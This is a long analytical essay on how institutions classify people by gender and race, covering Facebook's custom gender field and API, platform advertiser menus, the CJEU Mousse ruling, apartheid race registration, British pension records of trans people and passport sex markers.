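In February 2014 Facebook added a "custom" setting to the profile page, with 56 further terms such as agender, genderqueer and non-binary. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Language Log's *58 Facebook genders*, a group of LGBT advocacy organisations helped draw up the list. Users could choose more than one term. A year later, Facebook replaced the list with a box where people using the site in American English could type whatever they liked.

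The sign-up page did not change. New users had to choose male or female before they could reach the profile page and enter a different gender. Facebook's *Create an Account*, a help page from October 2015, still lists gender among the details a new user enters.

### How a pronoun became a gender

Anyone who chose a custom gender also had to choose the pronoun "he", "she" or "they". Bivens queried the Graph API to see what outside programs received for these users, and found that the reply depended on the pronoun, not the gender. Three invented users illustrate this rule. All joined as "female" and later changed their profiles to "agender".

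| User | Answer at sign-up | Gender on the profile | Pronoun | Gender in the API's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Female | Agender | She | Female |
| Ben | Female | Agender | He | Male |
| Chris | Female | Agender | They | No value |

The three users gave identical answers to both questions about gender, and their friends see "agender" on all three profiles. But an outside program receives a different result for each user.

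Even if every user picks only one custom term, 56 terms and 3 pronouns make 168 combinations, which the API reduces to three outcomes. A developer who receives "female" cannot tell whether the user chose "female" or one of the 56 custom terms with the pronoun "she". For users who pick a custom term, the field labelled "gender" now records their pronoun.

Meta still described the same rule to developers in November 2026. The value is "male" or "female". If the user has a custom gender, the value depends on their pronoun, and Facebook omits it if the pronoun is neutral. An earlier version of the documentation said that Facebook omitted the value for every custom gender. Either Meta changed the rule or the documentation did not always match the software.

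Bivens attributes the design to advertising, arguing that gender data sells only in binary form and that Facebook wanted to offer its customers "real" people with marketable attributes. Facebook's 2012 prospectus for investors stressed "authentic identity", but this is fairly weak evidence about a gender field, since a company can want real names without wanting only two genders. Stronger evidence comes from Bivens's interview with Facebook, in which the company said it did not want to "break the system" for advertisers, marketers and developers by changing the sign-up page.

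Grammar probably played a part too. A site that sends messages such as "Wish her a happy birthday" needs a pronoun, and the custom setting supplied one. But grammar cannot explain why the API passed the pronoun on as a gender, when Facebook could have labelled it as a pronoun. Compatibility is a better explanation. Outside programs were already written to receive "male", "female" or nothing, and some might have failed on receiving "agender". Facebook could save their developers from having to change them by translating the new answers into the old ones. If that was the reason, a choice made in 2004, when gender was not on the sign-up page, limited what the company could conveniently do ten years later.

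### What queries from outside can show

Bivens concludes that Facebook's database stored "female" as the gender of a user who chose "gender questioning" and "she". The queries do not quite establish this. Facebook must have kept the words "gender questioning" somewhere, because it displayed them on the profile. Two designs would fit the evidence:

1. When the user saves the profile, the software writes "female" in the gender column and keeps the custom term in another place.
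2. The software stores only the custom term and the pronoun, and works out "female" each time an outside program requests the user's gender.

Both designs give the same reply to every query, so the only way to tell them apart is to read the code or the database, or ask the engineers. The difference doesn't matter to a developer who receives "female" either way. It matters more for the claim that Facebook misgendered people deep inside its system, because under the second design the wrong value would exist only in the replies.

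The queries also don't show what Facebook's own advertising software did with these users. An outside app finds no gender for Chris, but Facebook could still guess one from the pages Chris visits or use the sign-up answer.

The evidence about what other companies received is good, however, because any developer with access could repeat the queries, and Meta's later documentation matches the result. Once the category passes from Facebook into other people's programs, neither the user nor Facebook can easily correct it there.

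Bivens goes further, arguing that the same gender norms sustain both the practice and violence against transgender people. Queries to an API cannot test that claim or show whether anyone came to think of themselves differently because of a value they never saw.

### Ten platforms, from both sides

To see how other companies handled gender, Bivens and Haimson examined the ten most popular English-language social media platforms of summer 2015 in *Baking Gender Into Social Media Design* (2016). They went through each platform twice, once as a new user opening an account and once as a new advertiser creating an ad. They tried to get past each question on the sign-up forms without answering it. They also read the companies' terms, privacy policies and help pages.

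| Platform | Sign-up form | Profile | Advertiser's menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Male or female, compulsory | Custom, with compulsory pronoun | Male, female |
| Google+ | Male, female or other, compulsory | Custom, with compulsory pronoun | Male, female, unspecified |
| YouTube | Same as Google+ | No gender field | Male, female, unspecified |
| Blogspot | Same as Google+ | Users may leave gender unspecified | Male, female, unspecified |
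| Yahoo | Male or female, compulsory | Male or female | Male, female, unspecified |
| VK | Male or female, compulsory | Male or female | Male, female |
| Pinterest | Male or female, optional | Custom, without pronoun | Male, female, unspecified |
| Instagram | No gender field | Users may leave gender unspecified | Male, female |
| Twitter | No gender field | No gender field | Male, female |
| LinkedIn | No gender field | No gender field | Male, female |

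Every platform let advertisers select people by gender, including the two that never asked users about it. Twitter inferred gender from signals such as usernames and the accounts a person followed. LinkedIn told members in its help centre that it did not want to make "potentially incorrect assumptions" about their gender, but stated in its privacy policy that a name or picture might reveal it. These statements did not strictly contradict each other, since the first was about messages from customer service and the second about data use, but a member who read only the help centre would have got the wrong idea.

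Some of the data came from other platforms. Instagram belonged to Facebook and shared data with it for advertising. Pinterest had a more flexible design that let users type any gender without choosing a pronoun. But it also drew partly on their Facebook settings, so an advertiser might still reach them through the "male" or "female" they had once given Facebook. Pinterest's sign-up question also looked compulsory, although users could skip it.

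Yahoo had the opposite mismatch. Its members had to choose male or female, but its advertisers could also target people of unspecified gender, because Yahoo's advertisements, which ran through Bing, also reached non-members who had never filled in the form.

Bivens and Haimson suggest that custom genders were beginning to influence the menus for advertisers. They report a correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.04) between offering a non-binary option at sign-up and letting advertisers target "unspecified" users. This result depends on counting Google's sign-up form three times, because it was the only form with a non-binary option and Google+, YouTube and Blogspot all used it. If Google counts once, eight cases remain, the correlation falls to about 0.49 and p rises to about 0.22. A correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Yahoo's "unspecified" users also had nothing to do with custom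 genders.

The walkthroughs more firmly support a simpler point, that in 2015 one could not predict from a platform's sign-up form what its advertisers would see. Gender appeared on five of the eight separate sign-up forms but on all ten advertiser menus.

### Gender questions in 2026

Companies have since changed what users see more than what advertisers and developers see. According to a help page from July 2026, people with a Google account can specify their gender, decline to specify it, or add a custom gender and choose how Google refers to them. They can change this setting after signing up. Google uses the answer to select content, including advertisements, and to word messages such as "Send him a message", which becomes "Send them a message" if somebody declines to specify.

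Google also has a separate pronoun setting, where people can pick from a list, add their own or leave it empty. Google does not offer this setting in every language or region.

Advertisers have had a shorter menu. Google's *Gender*, a page for a version of its advertising software that closed in September 2024, lists male, female and unknown. It also lists "unspecified", which Google describes as a placeholder and not a real gender option. Someone who entered a custom gender on a sign-up form could at best be classed as "unknown".

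At least one version of Facebook's sign-up form no longer requires new users to choose between male and female. *Learn to create a Facebook account on desktop or mobile*, a wikiHow guide from 2023, lists the options in the Android app as Female, Male and Custom. Much less has changed in the data behind the form. In 2026 Meta still gives developers "male", "female" or no value, and gives advertisers a 1 for men and a 2 for women.

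### A railway ticket and two titles

Compulsory questions with two options have lasted longer in some other businesses. SNCF Connect, which sells French railway tickets online, required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, a French LGBT+ rights association, complained to the CNIL, the national data protection authority. It argued that a title corresponds to a gender identity and that nobody needs one to buy a ticket. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, allows organisations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation.

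The CNIL rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse took the matter to the French Council of State, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the law allowed a company to collect the two titles to personalise its commercial messages, as businesses commonly do.

The Court of Justice of the EU answered on 9 January 2025 in *Mousse* (C-394/23). Its press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), sets out two possible justifications. One is that the company needs the data to perform its contract with the customer. The data must be "objectively indispensable" for this purpose, and the Court found that addressing customers by gender does not appear to be. SNCF Connect could instead use a general greeting that suits everybody, which would be workable and less intrusive.

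The other possible justification is the company's legitimate interest in personalised messages. The Court said that collecting titles for this purpose is not necessary in any of three situations:

- The company did not tell customers about its interest when it collected the data.
- It uses the data beyond what is strictly necessary for that interest.
- Customers' rights and freedoms outweigh the interest, especially if the practice could expose people to discrimination because of their gender identity.

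Euronews (2025) reported that the Court had ruled that customers need not tell SNCF whether they are Mr or Mrs. That is the likely outcome, but the Court only interprets European law. The Council of State decides the dispute and must follow the Court's interpretation, as must other national courts with a similar question. A company may still be able to rely on legitimate interest if it avoids all three situations. The ruling concerns titles that a company collects to personalise its messages, so a business that asks for a different purpose, such as medical care, would have a different case.

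The Court considered whether the railway needed to ask for a title at all, so it did not have to decide whether there are more than two genders. Under that reasoning, adding a third title would not by itself have made the form lawful. This objection is more basic than the one Facebook answered in 2014 with 56 new terms. It also takes effect at the form, before any later layer, because a company cannot pass on to advertisers a title it never collected.

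## People who do not fit: residual categories and torque

A railway that stops asking for a title no longer has to decide how to classify a customer who is neither "Monsieur" nor "Madame". Hospitals and census offices can seldom drop their questions so easily, and many of their forms have a residual category, such as "other", for whatever fits nowhere else. A poor fit can also distort a person's life, which Bowker and Star call torque. Their main example is race classification under apartheid.

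### The box for everything else

*Enacting silence* (Star and Bowker, 2007) defines residual categories as those that a given classification system cannot formally represent. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) describes a residual category as the discarding of information that somebody, perhaps the form's designer, considers useless or outside the system's scope. The difference matters for gender fields. A form that requires people to choose male or female has no residual box, but some of the people who fill it in are residual in the 2007 sense because the form cannot represent them.

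Elegant Hack's *Calling SV IA's…* passed on the notice for a 2008 talk with the same title as Star's article. According to the notice, all working systems have residual categories because something always escapes formal description. Facebook's database had such a category, a code for "undefined", but users could not choose it when answering the compulsory sign-up question.

Star lists ten residual categories from surveys, including "refused to answer", "don't know", "response unidentifiable" and "incoherent". Each can cover very different people. An "incoherent" answer may come from someone with Alzheimer's disease, a speaker of a minority language, or someone tired of surveys. People refuse to answer because they are afraid, dislike the organisation that is asking, or doubt that it will keep their answers confidential. "None of the above" may hide something shameful or not yet discovered.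 The analyst sees only the code and would have to go back and talk to people to tell these cases apart.

Some things end up in residual categories only because they are rare. The official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand reserves codes ending in 99 for jobs "not elsewhere classified", and had 77 such categories when Star wrote. Statisticians put an occupation in one of them if too few people have it. Star objects that a rule based on numbers alone would make "Prime Minister" a residual category, as it would a few cases of bubonic plague in a list of diseases. The rule is sensible for labour statistics but dangerous for tracking disease, where a few cases may be the start of an epidemic.

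The first AIDS cases did not fit doctors' existing categories. In the late 1970s, doctors in San Francisco started to see Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer they associated with elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent, in otherwise healthy younger men. Most of these patients were gay, and an early name for the disease was "gay-related immune deficiency". Patients who were not gay or not male, such as people who had received blood transfusions, then puzzled doctors and stayed unclassified for several years. Star concludes that whether a case is residual depends on the question being asked. A doctor studying a disease of gay men would see a transfusion patient as an anomaly, while one who suspected a blood-borne infection would see an important clue.

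### Why the ICD scatters its leftovers

The ICD has no residual category at its top level, only smaller ones within its branches. Jacques Bertillon estimated that combining these would put more than half the causes of death in Paris in 1900 under "other."

A health official could learn almost nothing from a heap of that size, but the same entries still carry some information if they stay in their branches. One table from Berlin around the turn of the century listed 1,571 entries for acute bronchitis, 225 for chronic bronchitis and 12,844 for bronchitis without further description. Nearly nine in ten were vague, but they at least identified the disease as bronchitis.

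The committee also cared about appearances. When American delegates proposed dropping two ill-defined entries, one of them "children's convulsions", it refused because too many deaths would then move to "unknown causes" and discredit the statistics. Scattering uncertain deaths across many small rows therefore preserved what doctors knew, but it also made their ignorance harder to see, because a reader would have to find and add up those rows to discover how much was uncertain.

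Residual boxes have a legitimate use, because a doctor who has to name a precise disease without knowing it will record an error that looks like knowledge. But a doctor in a hurry can also use the box to save effort, and if it fills up, somebody eventually has to sort its contents too. *Of Lungs and Lungers* (Star and Bowker, 1996) describes a bacteriology manual that divided the "unclassified" strains associated with tuberculosis into four subtypes.

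### No box, two boxes, or a box that stops fitting

Sometimes a list has no box for a person. Facebook's old sign-up page, for example, had none for agender users. An "other" box would at least have recorded that such users existed.

An "other" box would not help a person to whom two boxes apply. Somebody with a black parent and a white parent may consider themselves both, and "other" records neither. In the 1990s, some Americans campaigned for the right to choose more than one race on the census. Many African-American leaders opposed the campaign, fearing that black communities would lose resources that depended on the count. In 1997 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal forms, decided that people could tick several races but would not have a "multiracial" box.

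A category can also fit a person for a time and then stop fitting. A tuberculosis patient may recover and later relapse, so somebody needs to examine the patient again and date the result, however many categories there are. The categories themselves may also change. American tuberculosis specialists at one point retired the term "quiescent", which they had used for cases between active and inactive, then brought it back in 1961 because more and more patients were neither. A patient could have changed category during this time even if their lungs stayed the same.

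### Torque and recording errors

Bowker and Star define torque as the twisting that occurs when a formal classification does not match a person's biographical trajectory (roughly, the course of their life), memberships or location.

Star (2000), in *Re: apartheid racial categorization*, an email to a discussion list, explains torque in terms of different speeds. Classifications develop, break up and get reformed, while people's lives and careers follow their own timetables. The two pull against each other unless they happen to line up. Star imagines a young person coming out as gay in 1965, whose parents send them to a psychiatrist. The psychiatrist finds homosexuality in the official manual of mental disorders, commits the patient to an asylum and gives them hormone injections, as happened to a friend of Star's. By 1995 the patient might have had other troubles, but no psychiatrist could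 have used that category against them, because gay activists had got it removed.

The psychiatrist's diagnosis in 1965 was correct according to the manual, and a more careful clerk would have recorded the same thing. A record that departs from the rules can be fixed by applying them properly, but torque can occur even when everyone has followed the rules.

A case from South Africa shows what an ordinary error looks like. Police in Natal arrested a man known as D.L., whom they accused of removing pages from his passbook, the identity document that black South Africans had to carry. He could not pay the £10 fine, so he went to jail, and his prison record then kept him from finding work. A friend later discovered that the printers had left out pages 33 to 48 and included pages 49 to 64 twice. After a long and expensive appeal, the Supreme Court set the conviction aside. The court could correct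 the error because D.L. had in fact not removed any pages, whereas there was no such fact to go back to for many of the people whom South African officials classified by race.

Star and Bowker had written earlier about torque among tuberculosis patients, drawing on Thomas Mann's novel *The Magic Mountain* and on *Timetables*, Julius Roth's study of life in tuberculosis hospitals. Patients could wait months or years for release, and their privileges depended on how doctors graded them, so they bargained over their grades. Meanwhile, work and family life outside went on without them. Mann's novel suggests how such a life might feel, but Roth's observations are better evidence of what patients did.

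### Race classification in South Africa

South Africa was segregated long before apartheid, but in that period it had no single legal definition of race. Deborah Posel (2001), in *What's in a name?*, describes how the same person could be "Coloured" (the official term for people of mixed descent) when looking for work and "native" when marrying under African customary law. A 1936 law let well-educated "natives" petition for promotion to Coloured.

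The National Party, which came to power in 1948, wanted every citizen to have one race for all purposes. In 1950 it passed the Population Registration Act, which provided for classifying people by race, and the Group Areas Act, which used race to determine where they could live. Bowker and Star list four groups: Europeans, Asiatics, Coloureds, and "natives" or Bantu, meaning black Africans. The original Act defined only three, according to Posel. Indians were a subdivision of the Coloured group until a later amendment made them a separate group.

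The Act defined a Coloured person as one "who is not a white person nor a native", which on paper put about a million people in a residual category. The legislators had placed this category at the top level, where the ICD's designers refused to have a residual category. Most of the borderline cases came from this group. Its members did not necessarily see themselves as leftovers. Some people who appealed against being classified as "native" described a distinct Coloured way of life with its own speech, food and standards.

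Officials based the first classification on the 1951 census. Posel found that the government gave many of the temporary census jobs to loyal white supporters, who were typically unemployed and poorly educated. The census-takers sent the completed forms to the Director of Census with a photograph of each person, but the census-takers' judgment usually settled the matter. From 1953, officials of the Department of Native Affairs could also classify people, and teams went to workplaces, railway stations and residential areas to do so. Classifications were binding, but the Director could change them after giving the person notice and a hearing.

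The two Acts of 1950 could also contradict each other. Under the Population Registration Act, officials generally gave the child of a mixed couple the race of the parent with fewer privileges. Under the Group Areas Act, the child would presumably count as a member of the father's group until adulthood, so that the family could live together. Horrell, who documented the system for the South African Institute of Race Relations, gave the example of a child with an Indian father and an African mother. The child might grow up in an Indian area, receive an identity card at sixteen that said "African", and have to leave home. This was Horrell's reading of the laws in 1958, not a count of actual children. It is a clear example of torque because both classifications are correct but conflict when the child turns sixteen.

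### Strict definitions and judgements on sight

Bowker and Star attribute much of apartheid's cruelty to its mixing of two kinds of category. An Aristotelian category has strict conditions that every member must meet. A prototypical category works by resemblance to a typical example, which is how most people recognise a chair. Apartheid required Aristotelian categories, because segregating benches, schools and marriages meant knowing exactly who belonged where. But its tests were prototypical, defining a white person as someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, unless they looked white but were generally accepted as Coloured.

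Officials judged appearance in whatever way they liked. Some pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it stayed, and others felt earlobes, which they believed were softer in black people. One claimed he could recognise a Coloured person by the way he spat. "General acceptance" was an even looser test. Newspapers reported that playing soccer or sleeping in a low bed suggested a "native", while rugby and a high bed suggested a Coloured person. An appeal board in Cape Town counted a man's waiter's uniform as evidence that he was Coloured. An investigation took about twelve minutes on average, and people further back in the queue could hear the questions and answers.

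These tests could not classify some people. In 1983 a nurse found a newborn girl on the steps of a Johannesburg hospital. Nobody could say which race her community accepted her as, because she did not yet have a community. Staff at another hospital could not decide whether an unconscious patient belonged in the European or the Coloured ward, so they put her in a side ward by herself. Bowker and Star call this "a living architecture of a residual category".

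They also see a parallel to the ICD in Cape Town's schools. Several white schools quietly admitted light-skinned Coloured children, so that no single school took them all and lost its white status. If a principal considered a child too dark, he told the parents the school was full. This avoided an argument and left the parents with no official reason to appeal against.

Because there were two kinds of test, one could overrule the other. Sandra Laing had white parents, but her school expelled her at ten because she looked Coloured, and officials reclassified her. She could then legally live with her family only as a registered servant. Her parents appealed as far as the Supreme Court, and after two years she was officially white again, but the parents of white pupils still did not want her in their children's schools. By 1983 she was estranged from her family, was living with a black man,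 and had applied for another reclassification so that they could live together legally.

### Appeals and repeated changes

People had thirty days to object to their classification, and an appeal took fourteen months on average. During the appeal, a child whose parents wanted her classified as white could not attend a white school, and if she attended a Coloured one, officials could use that as evidence that she was Coloured. Some families chose correspondence courses instead, and one girl in Cape Town studied by post for eight years.

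Bowker and Star reproduce the figures for 1968:

| Change of classification | People reclassified | At their own request |
|---|---:|---:|
| White to Coloured | 9 | 1 |
| Coloured to White | 91 | 91 |
| Coloured to Bantu | 29 | 3 |
| Bantu to Coloured | 136 | 136 |

All 227 people who moved to a more privileged group had asked to do so. Of the 38 who moved to a less privileged one, 34 had not asked. Officials presumably reopened those 34 cases themselves or acted on information from someone else, since anyone could report a neighbour or a rival.

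Bowker and Star say that about 100,000 people applied for reclassification and that few succeeded. In their introduction, they call these applications formal appeals. Posel, however, writes that cases before the appeal board were "remarkably few and far between". The accounts may be compatible, because an application to an official was not necessarily an appeal to the board. Although 100,000 applicants would be a small part of the whole population, they would be a large number compared with the roughly one million people in the Coloured group.

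Neither account records how many people thought their classification was wrong. Appealing to the highest level was expensive, and one man who had to prove that he was European complained that the attempt itself aroused suspicion. The courts' decisions suggest that the boards were too strict. The legal scholar Bamford found in 1967 that judges had upheld the board in only one of ten reported cases on the merits. But people who could pay for a court case, or had a strong one, were probably not typical.

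Officials reclassified Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician from Cape Town, by race for much of his life. His father was Coloured and his mother white, and officials first classified him as white. Under apartheid they changed this to Coloured, then changed it twice more as he married women of different races and moved to different neighbourhoods. When he was fifty, he and his Asian wife, Farina, both became Coloured, which allowed them to live together with their children. Bowker and Star write that this was the fifth time he had crossed the race lines, but they list five classifications, which makes four changes. Officials defended apartheid by claiming that races were natural and should develop separately, yet they changed Wilkinson's race to match his marriages and addresses.

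### What the officials knew

Bowker and Star write that the Nationalists tried to classify people in a completely Aristotelian way and failed. Posel, who used parliamentary debates, official letters and the files of individual appeals, argues that the government left its racial definitions vague on purpose. It rejected some politicians' demands that race depend on "blood" alone. In 1951 the Secretary for Native Affairs wrote that determining everyone's race precisely would be "an uneconomical waste of time and money". A Minister of the Interior told parliament that the test was the judgement of society.

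Posel argues that the vagueness gave officials more power. If they had claimed to apply a scientific test, a scientist could have shown they were wrong. They needed no training or written reasons to use common sense, and the government assumed that any white official had enough of it. Since almost anything could count as evidence, including a person's bed or beer, people also learned to see race in every part of life. Posel's companion article, *Race as Common Sense* (2001), likewise links the officials' power to their open recognition that the categories were constructs.

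Apartheid only partly fits Bowker and Star's idea of naturalisation, in which people forget that somebody made a category. Its designers knew that convention decided which race each person was assigned to, but they took it for granted that races existed. Posel found that nobody questioned this in the parliamentary debate on the Act. It seems that people can use a category very effectively while knowing that its boundaries are conventional, as long as everyone has to act on them.

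Posel also shows that people who appealed often used the officials' own criteria. They told the board that their hair was straight, that they had no "native" visitors, or that they ate meat, rice and vegetables at midday. Posel takes this as a sign of how widely South Africans shared these ideas about race. It is weaker evidence of what the appellants believed, because anyone who wanted to win had to offer the kind of proof the board accepted.

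The vagueness also had disadvantages for the government. David Wong was born in China to Chinese parents and lived in a white neighbourhood of Durban. His neighbours swore that they accepted him as white, so under the law he received a white identity card. After an uproar in parliament, the government amended the Act so that people who admitted to a particular descent would be classified by it. *The Book of Life* (2014) traces a longer shift in the basis for classification, from community acceptance in the early 1950s to descent established from paperwork by the late 1960s.

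However, the paperwork depended partly on the earlier judgements. According to Slipnet, officials in the 1970s classified many children at birth, without anyone noticing, from the answers their parents had given to the 1951 census. A temporary worker's opinion of a stranger could therefore determine the recorded descent of a baby born twenty years later.

### From the race register to the sign-up form

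Bowker and Star say that the South African case relates directly to every information system that attaches categories to people. Their introduction places the case on a continuum with the grading of tuberculosis patients. They concede that apartheid is an extreme case and that not all systems classify people so completely or with such serious consequences. The question is whether a gender field on a website belongs on the same continuum.

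The apartheid state could compel people in ways that no website can. From August 1966, everyone over sixteen had to be able to produce an identity card that stated their race. Between 1950 and 1980 the courts convicted more than 11,500 people of interracial sex, which could mean as little as a kiss, and police had instructions to feel bedsheets for warmth. A single racial classification affected where people could live, go to school and work, and whom they could marry. Someone who dislikes a sign-up form can close the page, lie, or give a different answer on another site. No official examines their hair, and the gender recorded in a database does not stop them from going home to their family.

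Torque depends on somebody having the power to act on the category, for example by refusing a person a job, a home or a payment. Sandra Laing's classification changed her life because a school could expel her and the law could separate her from her parents. Without that enforcement, an official's opinion of her race would have been an insult, but it could not have determined where she lived. The South African evidence therefore does not support the continuum if it means that a web form does the same kind of harm to a lesser degree.

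In both systems, someone other than the person concerned writes the list, and everyone has to take a value from it. The value then reaches people who don't know about the doubts behind it. A South African employer saw a race on an identity card but not the twelve-minute interview. An outside developer who received "female" from Facebook could not see that the user had written "agender".

Between these extremes, some systems do serious harm without any police. In the 1980s, American health insurers were not allowed to discriminate by sexual orientation, but they could use age, marital status and address. Star reports that a single man between 18 and 40 in the Castro, a gay neighbourhood of San Francisco, might be refused insurance because the company guessed that he was gay and therefore more likely to get AIDS. Unlike a South African seeking a different racial classification, he was free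 to move or try another company, but he could still lose access to medical care because of a guess he had no chance to correct.

The harm depends on what a person loses by refusing the category, how many institutions use it and how quickly the person can get it changed. A system can be harsh in one of these respects and lenient in another, so a single scale from mild to extreme is misleading. A website's gender field is usually mild in all three as long as only the website uses it. A government's record of a person's sex is much harder to avoid, because other institutions rely on it and people cannot switch governments as easily as they switch websites.

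## Government records of sex and gender

Government offices copy a person's recorded sex from one another, and wages, pensions and travel can depend on it. Nobody can decline to have their sex recorded, because whoever registers the birth provides it first.

In January 1958, the British Ministry of Supply moved Jonathan Ferguson, a technical writer, into a job category with a higher salary, although his work stayed the same. Officials had just amended his birth registration from "female" to "male", and the civil service paid men more. Hicks (2019), in *Hacking the Cis-tem*, traces Ferguson and hundreds of other transgender Britons through government files. Treasury officials worried that Ferguson might also claim the male rate for his earlier years. The Admiralty advised a trans woman on its staff to delay official recognition until at least January 1960, because equal pay for women was coming,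 and to keep wearing men's clothes until then.

### Corrections by hand

The National Insurance card caused trans people the most trouble. Workers paid into National Insurance, a state scheme, for pensions and sickness benefits. Employers could not legally hire anyone without seeing their card, which gave the holder's birth name and sex. A trans person whose card did not match their appearance had to explain their history to each new employer or go without work. From 1954, trans people wrote to the Ministry of Pensions and National Insurance to ask for a correction.

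Officials often agreed, but they treated the change as correcting a mistake, because the government held that nobody could change sex. Two witnesses, usually including a doctor, swore that the sex recorded at birth was wrong. Once the registrar had amended the certificate, the ministry could change the card. Officials expected this explanation to be harder to believe in the case of the woman at the Admiralty, who had two biological children. It also failed for people who changed more than once, and a civil servant wrote in 1963 that "quite a number" did.

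Hicks found that applicants with steady jobs, especially white-collar ones, did better than others. Hicks adds that race must have mattered too, but cites no file for this. Even successful applicants lost some privacy, because the ministry opened a file on each applicant, added the name to a handwritten central list, and shared the list with government doctors who wanted it for research.

### What changed with the computer

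In July 1962 the ministry inaugurated a mainframe computer, the EMIDEC 2400, to run a new pension scheme with more than 32 million accounts. Its programmers started from the existing rules for paper accounts, and women working in punching pools typed the old records onto cards. The changeover took years, and in the mid-1960s clerks still used ledger books to pay most pensioners.

By 1975 the government had reversed its policy on the cards. In a memo that June, an official wrote that a card must show the holder's original name and title. One reason was that employers no longer needed to see the card. Under a law that took effect in April 1975, they collected contributions along with income tax and needed only a name and an insurance number. The other reason was that a new card might encourage a man "to believe that the department accepts his 'change of sex'" and to claim benefits as a woman,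 and that he might use it as an identity card. The department would still address letters to any name a person liked.

Hicks objects that officials treated the card as both too unimportant and too important to change. Both reasons can be true, since a card that employers never see may still help its holder elsewhere. But officials treated that usefulness only as a reason to refuse the applicants.

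The department told applicants in a 1976 form letter that men and women now paid contributions at the same rates, "with certain exceptions". Sex still mattered to the scheme because women could draw a state pension at 60 and men at 65. One memo from 1980 is about refunds of payments people had made after the age of 60.

Memos from 1980 also show how the computer handled these accounts:

1. The account of "each known transsexual" carried an indicator.
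2. The indicator produced what officials called "compatibility check failures", which took the account out of automatic processing.
3. A special section, RD2B, then dealt with the query wholly or partly by hand, using its own form.

### What the files prove about intent

Hicks concludes that officials deliberately designed these failures so that trans people could exist in the system only as exceptions and would have a harder time getting benefits. On this reading, the pension computer is one of the earliest examples of algorithmic bias.

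The files prove intent for the cards, because an official wrote that the department did not want to appear to recognise a change of sex. The evidence of intent is weaker for the indicator, whose stated purpose was to send all queries to the special section. Officials may have wanted this to obstruct people, as Hicks believes, or to keep the details from ordinary clerks, since the ministry already barred junior staff from these files. They may also have thought that a few hundred accounts among 32 million were not worth a programmer's time.

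Hicks's best evidence against the last explanation is that the department had written instructions for "run of the mill" cases, which its programmers could have turned into code. This shows that officials had an alternative, but not why they rejected it. Hicks quotes no program specification and gives no figures on how often flagged accounts led to delays or refusals. Even if the designers meant to be discreet, the slow manual process could have harmed people who depended on their pensions.

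It is also hard to say how much the computer contributed. The memo refusing new cards came thirteen years after the EMIDEC started work but less than three months after the law removed the employers' check, so the change in the law looks like the more immediate cause. Hicks argues that officials used the limits of a system they had helped to build to justify a policy they preferred.

### One character in a passport

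A National Insurance card only had to work in Britain, whereas a passport has to work at every border. Its format comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. In ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents*, sex is a mandatory field, while place of birth is optional. The specification for the field does not define sex. It gives three permitted values, and the third looks different to a person and to a scanner:

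| What the issuing state wants to record | Printed on the page | In the machine-readable lines |
|---|---|---|
| Female | F | F |
| Male | M | M |
| Sex not specified | X | < |

In a passport's machine-readable zone, an X is recorded as "<", the filler character that also stands for the spaces in a name and any other position a state leaves empty. A government may issue an X to a citizen because they are non-binary, but a foreign scanner receives the same character it would for a blank. The X is thus a residual category that covers everyone whose sex the issuing state did not want to give, for whatever reason.

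Border systems find each item in a passport's machine-readable text by its position. Sex is always the 21st character of the second line, and the expiry date starts at the 22nd. If one country deleted the sex field, scanners elsewhere would read the expiry date from the wrong place. A country could in principle print X in every passport, but it cannot remove the field without leaving the common format.

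Officials have considered dropping the requirement to show the holder's gender on travel documents. The New Zealand Passport Office's *Displaying the holder's gender on travel documents*, a 2012 paper for ICAO, recommended keeping the requirement for now, reviewing it when removal would disrupt border systems less, and applying any change to all travel documents at once. ICAO has since put a review of the mandatory and optional data before its advisory group. New Zealand's advice was based on the cost of changing other people's equipment, much like Facebook's treatment of custom genders.

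### The American rule since 2025

The shared format lets each state decide what its letters mean, and the United States has used several rules. Until 2010, applicants could change the marker only after sex reassignment surgery. From June 2010, a doctor's certificate about treatment for transition was enough, according to the Center for HIV Law and Policy's *U.S. Department of State Foreign Affairs Manual Revisions* (2010). The State Department later stopped asking for medical evidence. Its manual of December 2024 let applicants choose M or F themselves, whatever their other documents showed, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS recalls Foreign Affairs Manual section allowing self-certification of gender* (2025). They could also choose X.

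On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14168, under which the federal government recognises two sexes and regards a person's sex as an "immutable biological classification". The order covers identity documents and every federal form that asks for a person's sex. The U.S. State Department's *25 State 11402* (2025), a cable to embassies, applied the order's definition to visas. In April, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services' *Recognizing Male and Female Sexes* (2025) adopted it for benefit applications and documents.

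As of December 2026, the U.S. State Department no longer issues passports with an X and prints only the M or F that matches the holder's sex at birth, according to its page for applicants, *Sex Markers in Passports*. Older passports remain valid until they expire, the holder replaces them or the Department invalidates them. Passports now in use therefore follow at least two rules. An F may reflect the sex on a birth record or the holder's own choice, and a border officer cannot tell which from the letter.

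The State Department also has to determine each applicant's sex at birth. *Trump’s State Department Admits to Investigating All Passport Applicants*, an October 2026 newsletter article by Vaca, quotes the Department's instructions to its staff. For most applicants, staff don't need to do extra research. If there are signs of an earlier change, they compare the applicant's documents with the Department's databases and may ask for hospital, religious or early school records. The headline's claim that all applicants are investigated therefore goes further than the quoted instructions. But the Department can now use old applications as evidence that someone changed their marker, even if the change was officially approved years ago.

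Staff refer applicants who cannot document a male or female sex at birth to a central office. The British pension department similarly used a special office for people who did not fit its two-value field.

### The case for and against the passport policy

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in February 2025 on behalf of seven transgender and non-binary people. Judge Julia Kobick, in Massachusetts, blocked the policy for six of them in April and for a much larger class in June. On 6 November 2025 the Supreme Court suspended that order, so the State Department could enforce the policy while the case continued.

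The administration argues that sex is a biological fact and that a passport is accurate only if it records that fact. The Supreme Court's majority found this persuasive enough to rule for the administration temporarily. It compared listing sex at birth to listing country of birth, reasoning that in both cases the government attests to a historical fact without treating anyone differently. It also gave weight to the policy's implications for foreign affairs.

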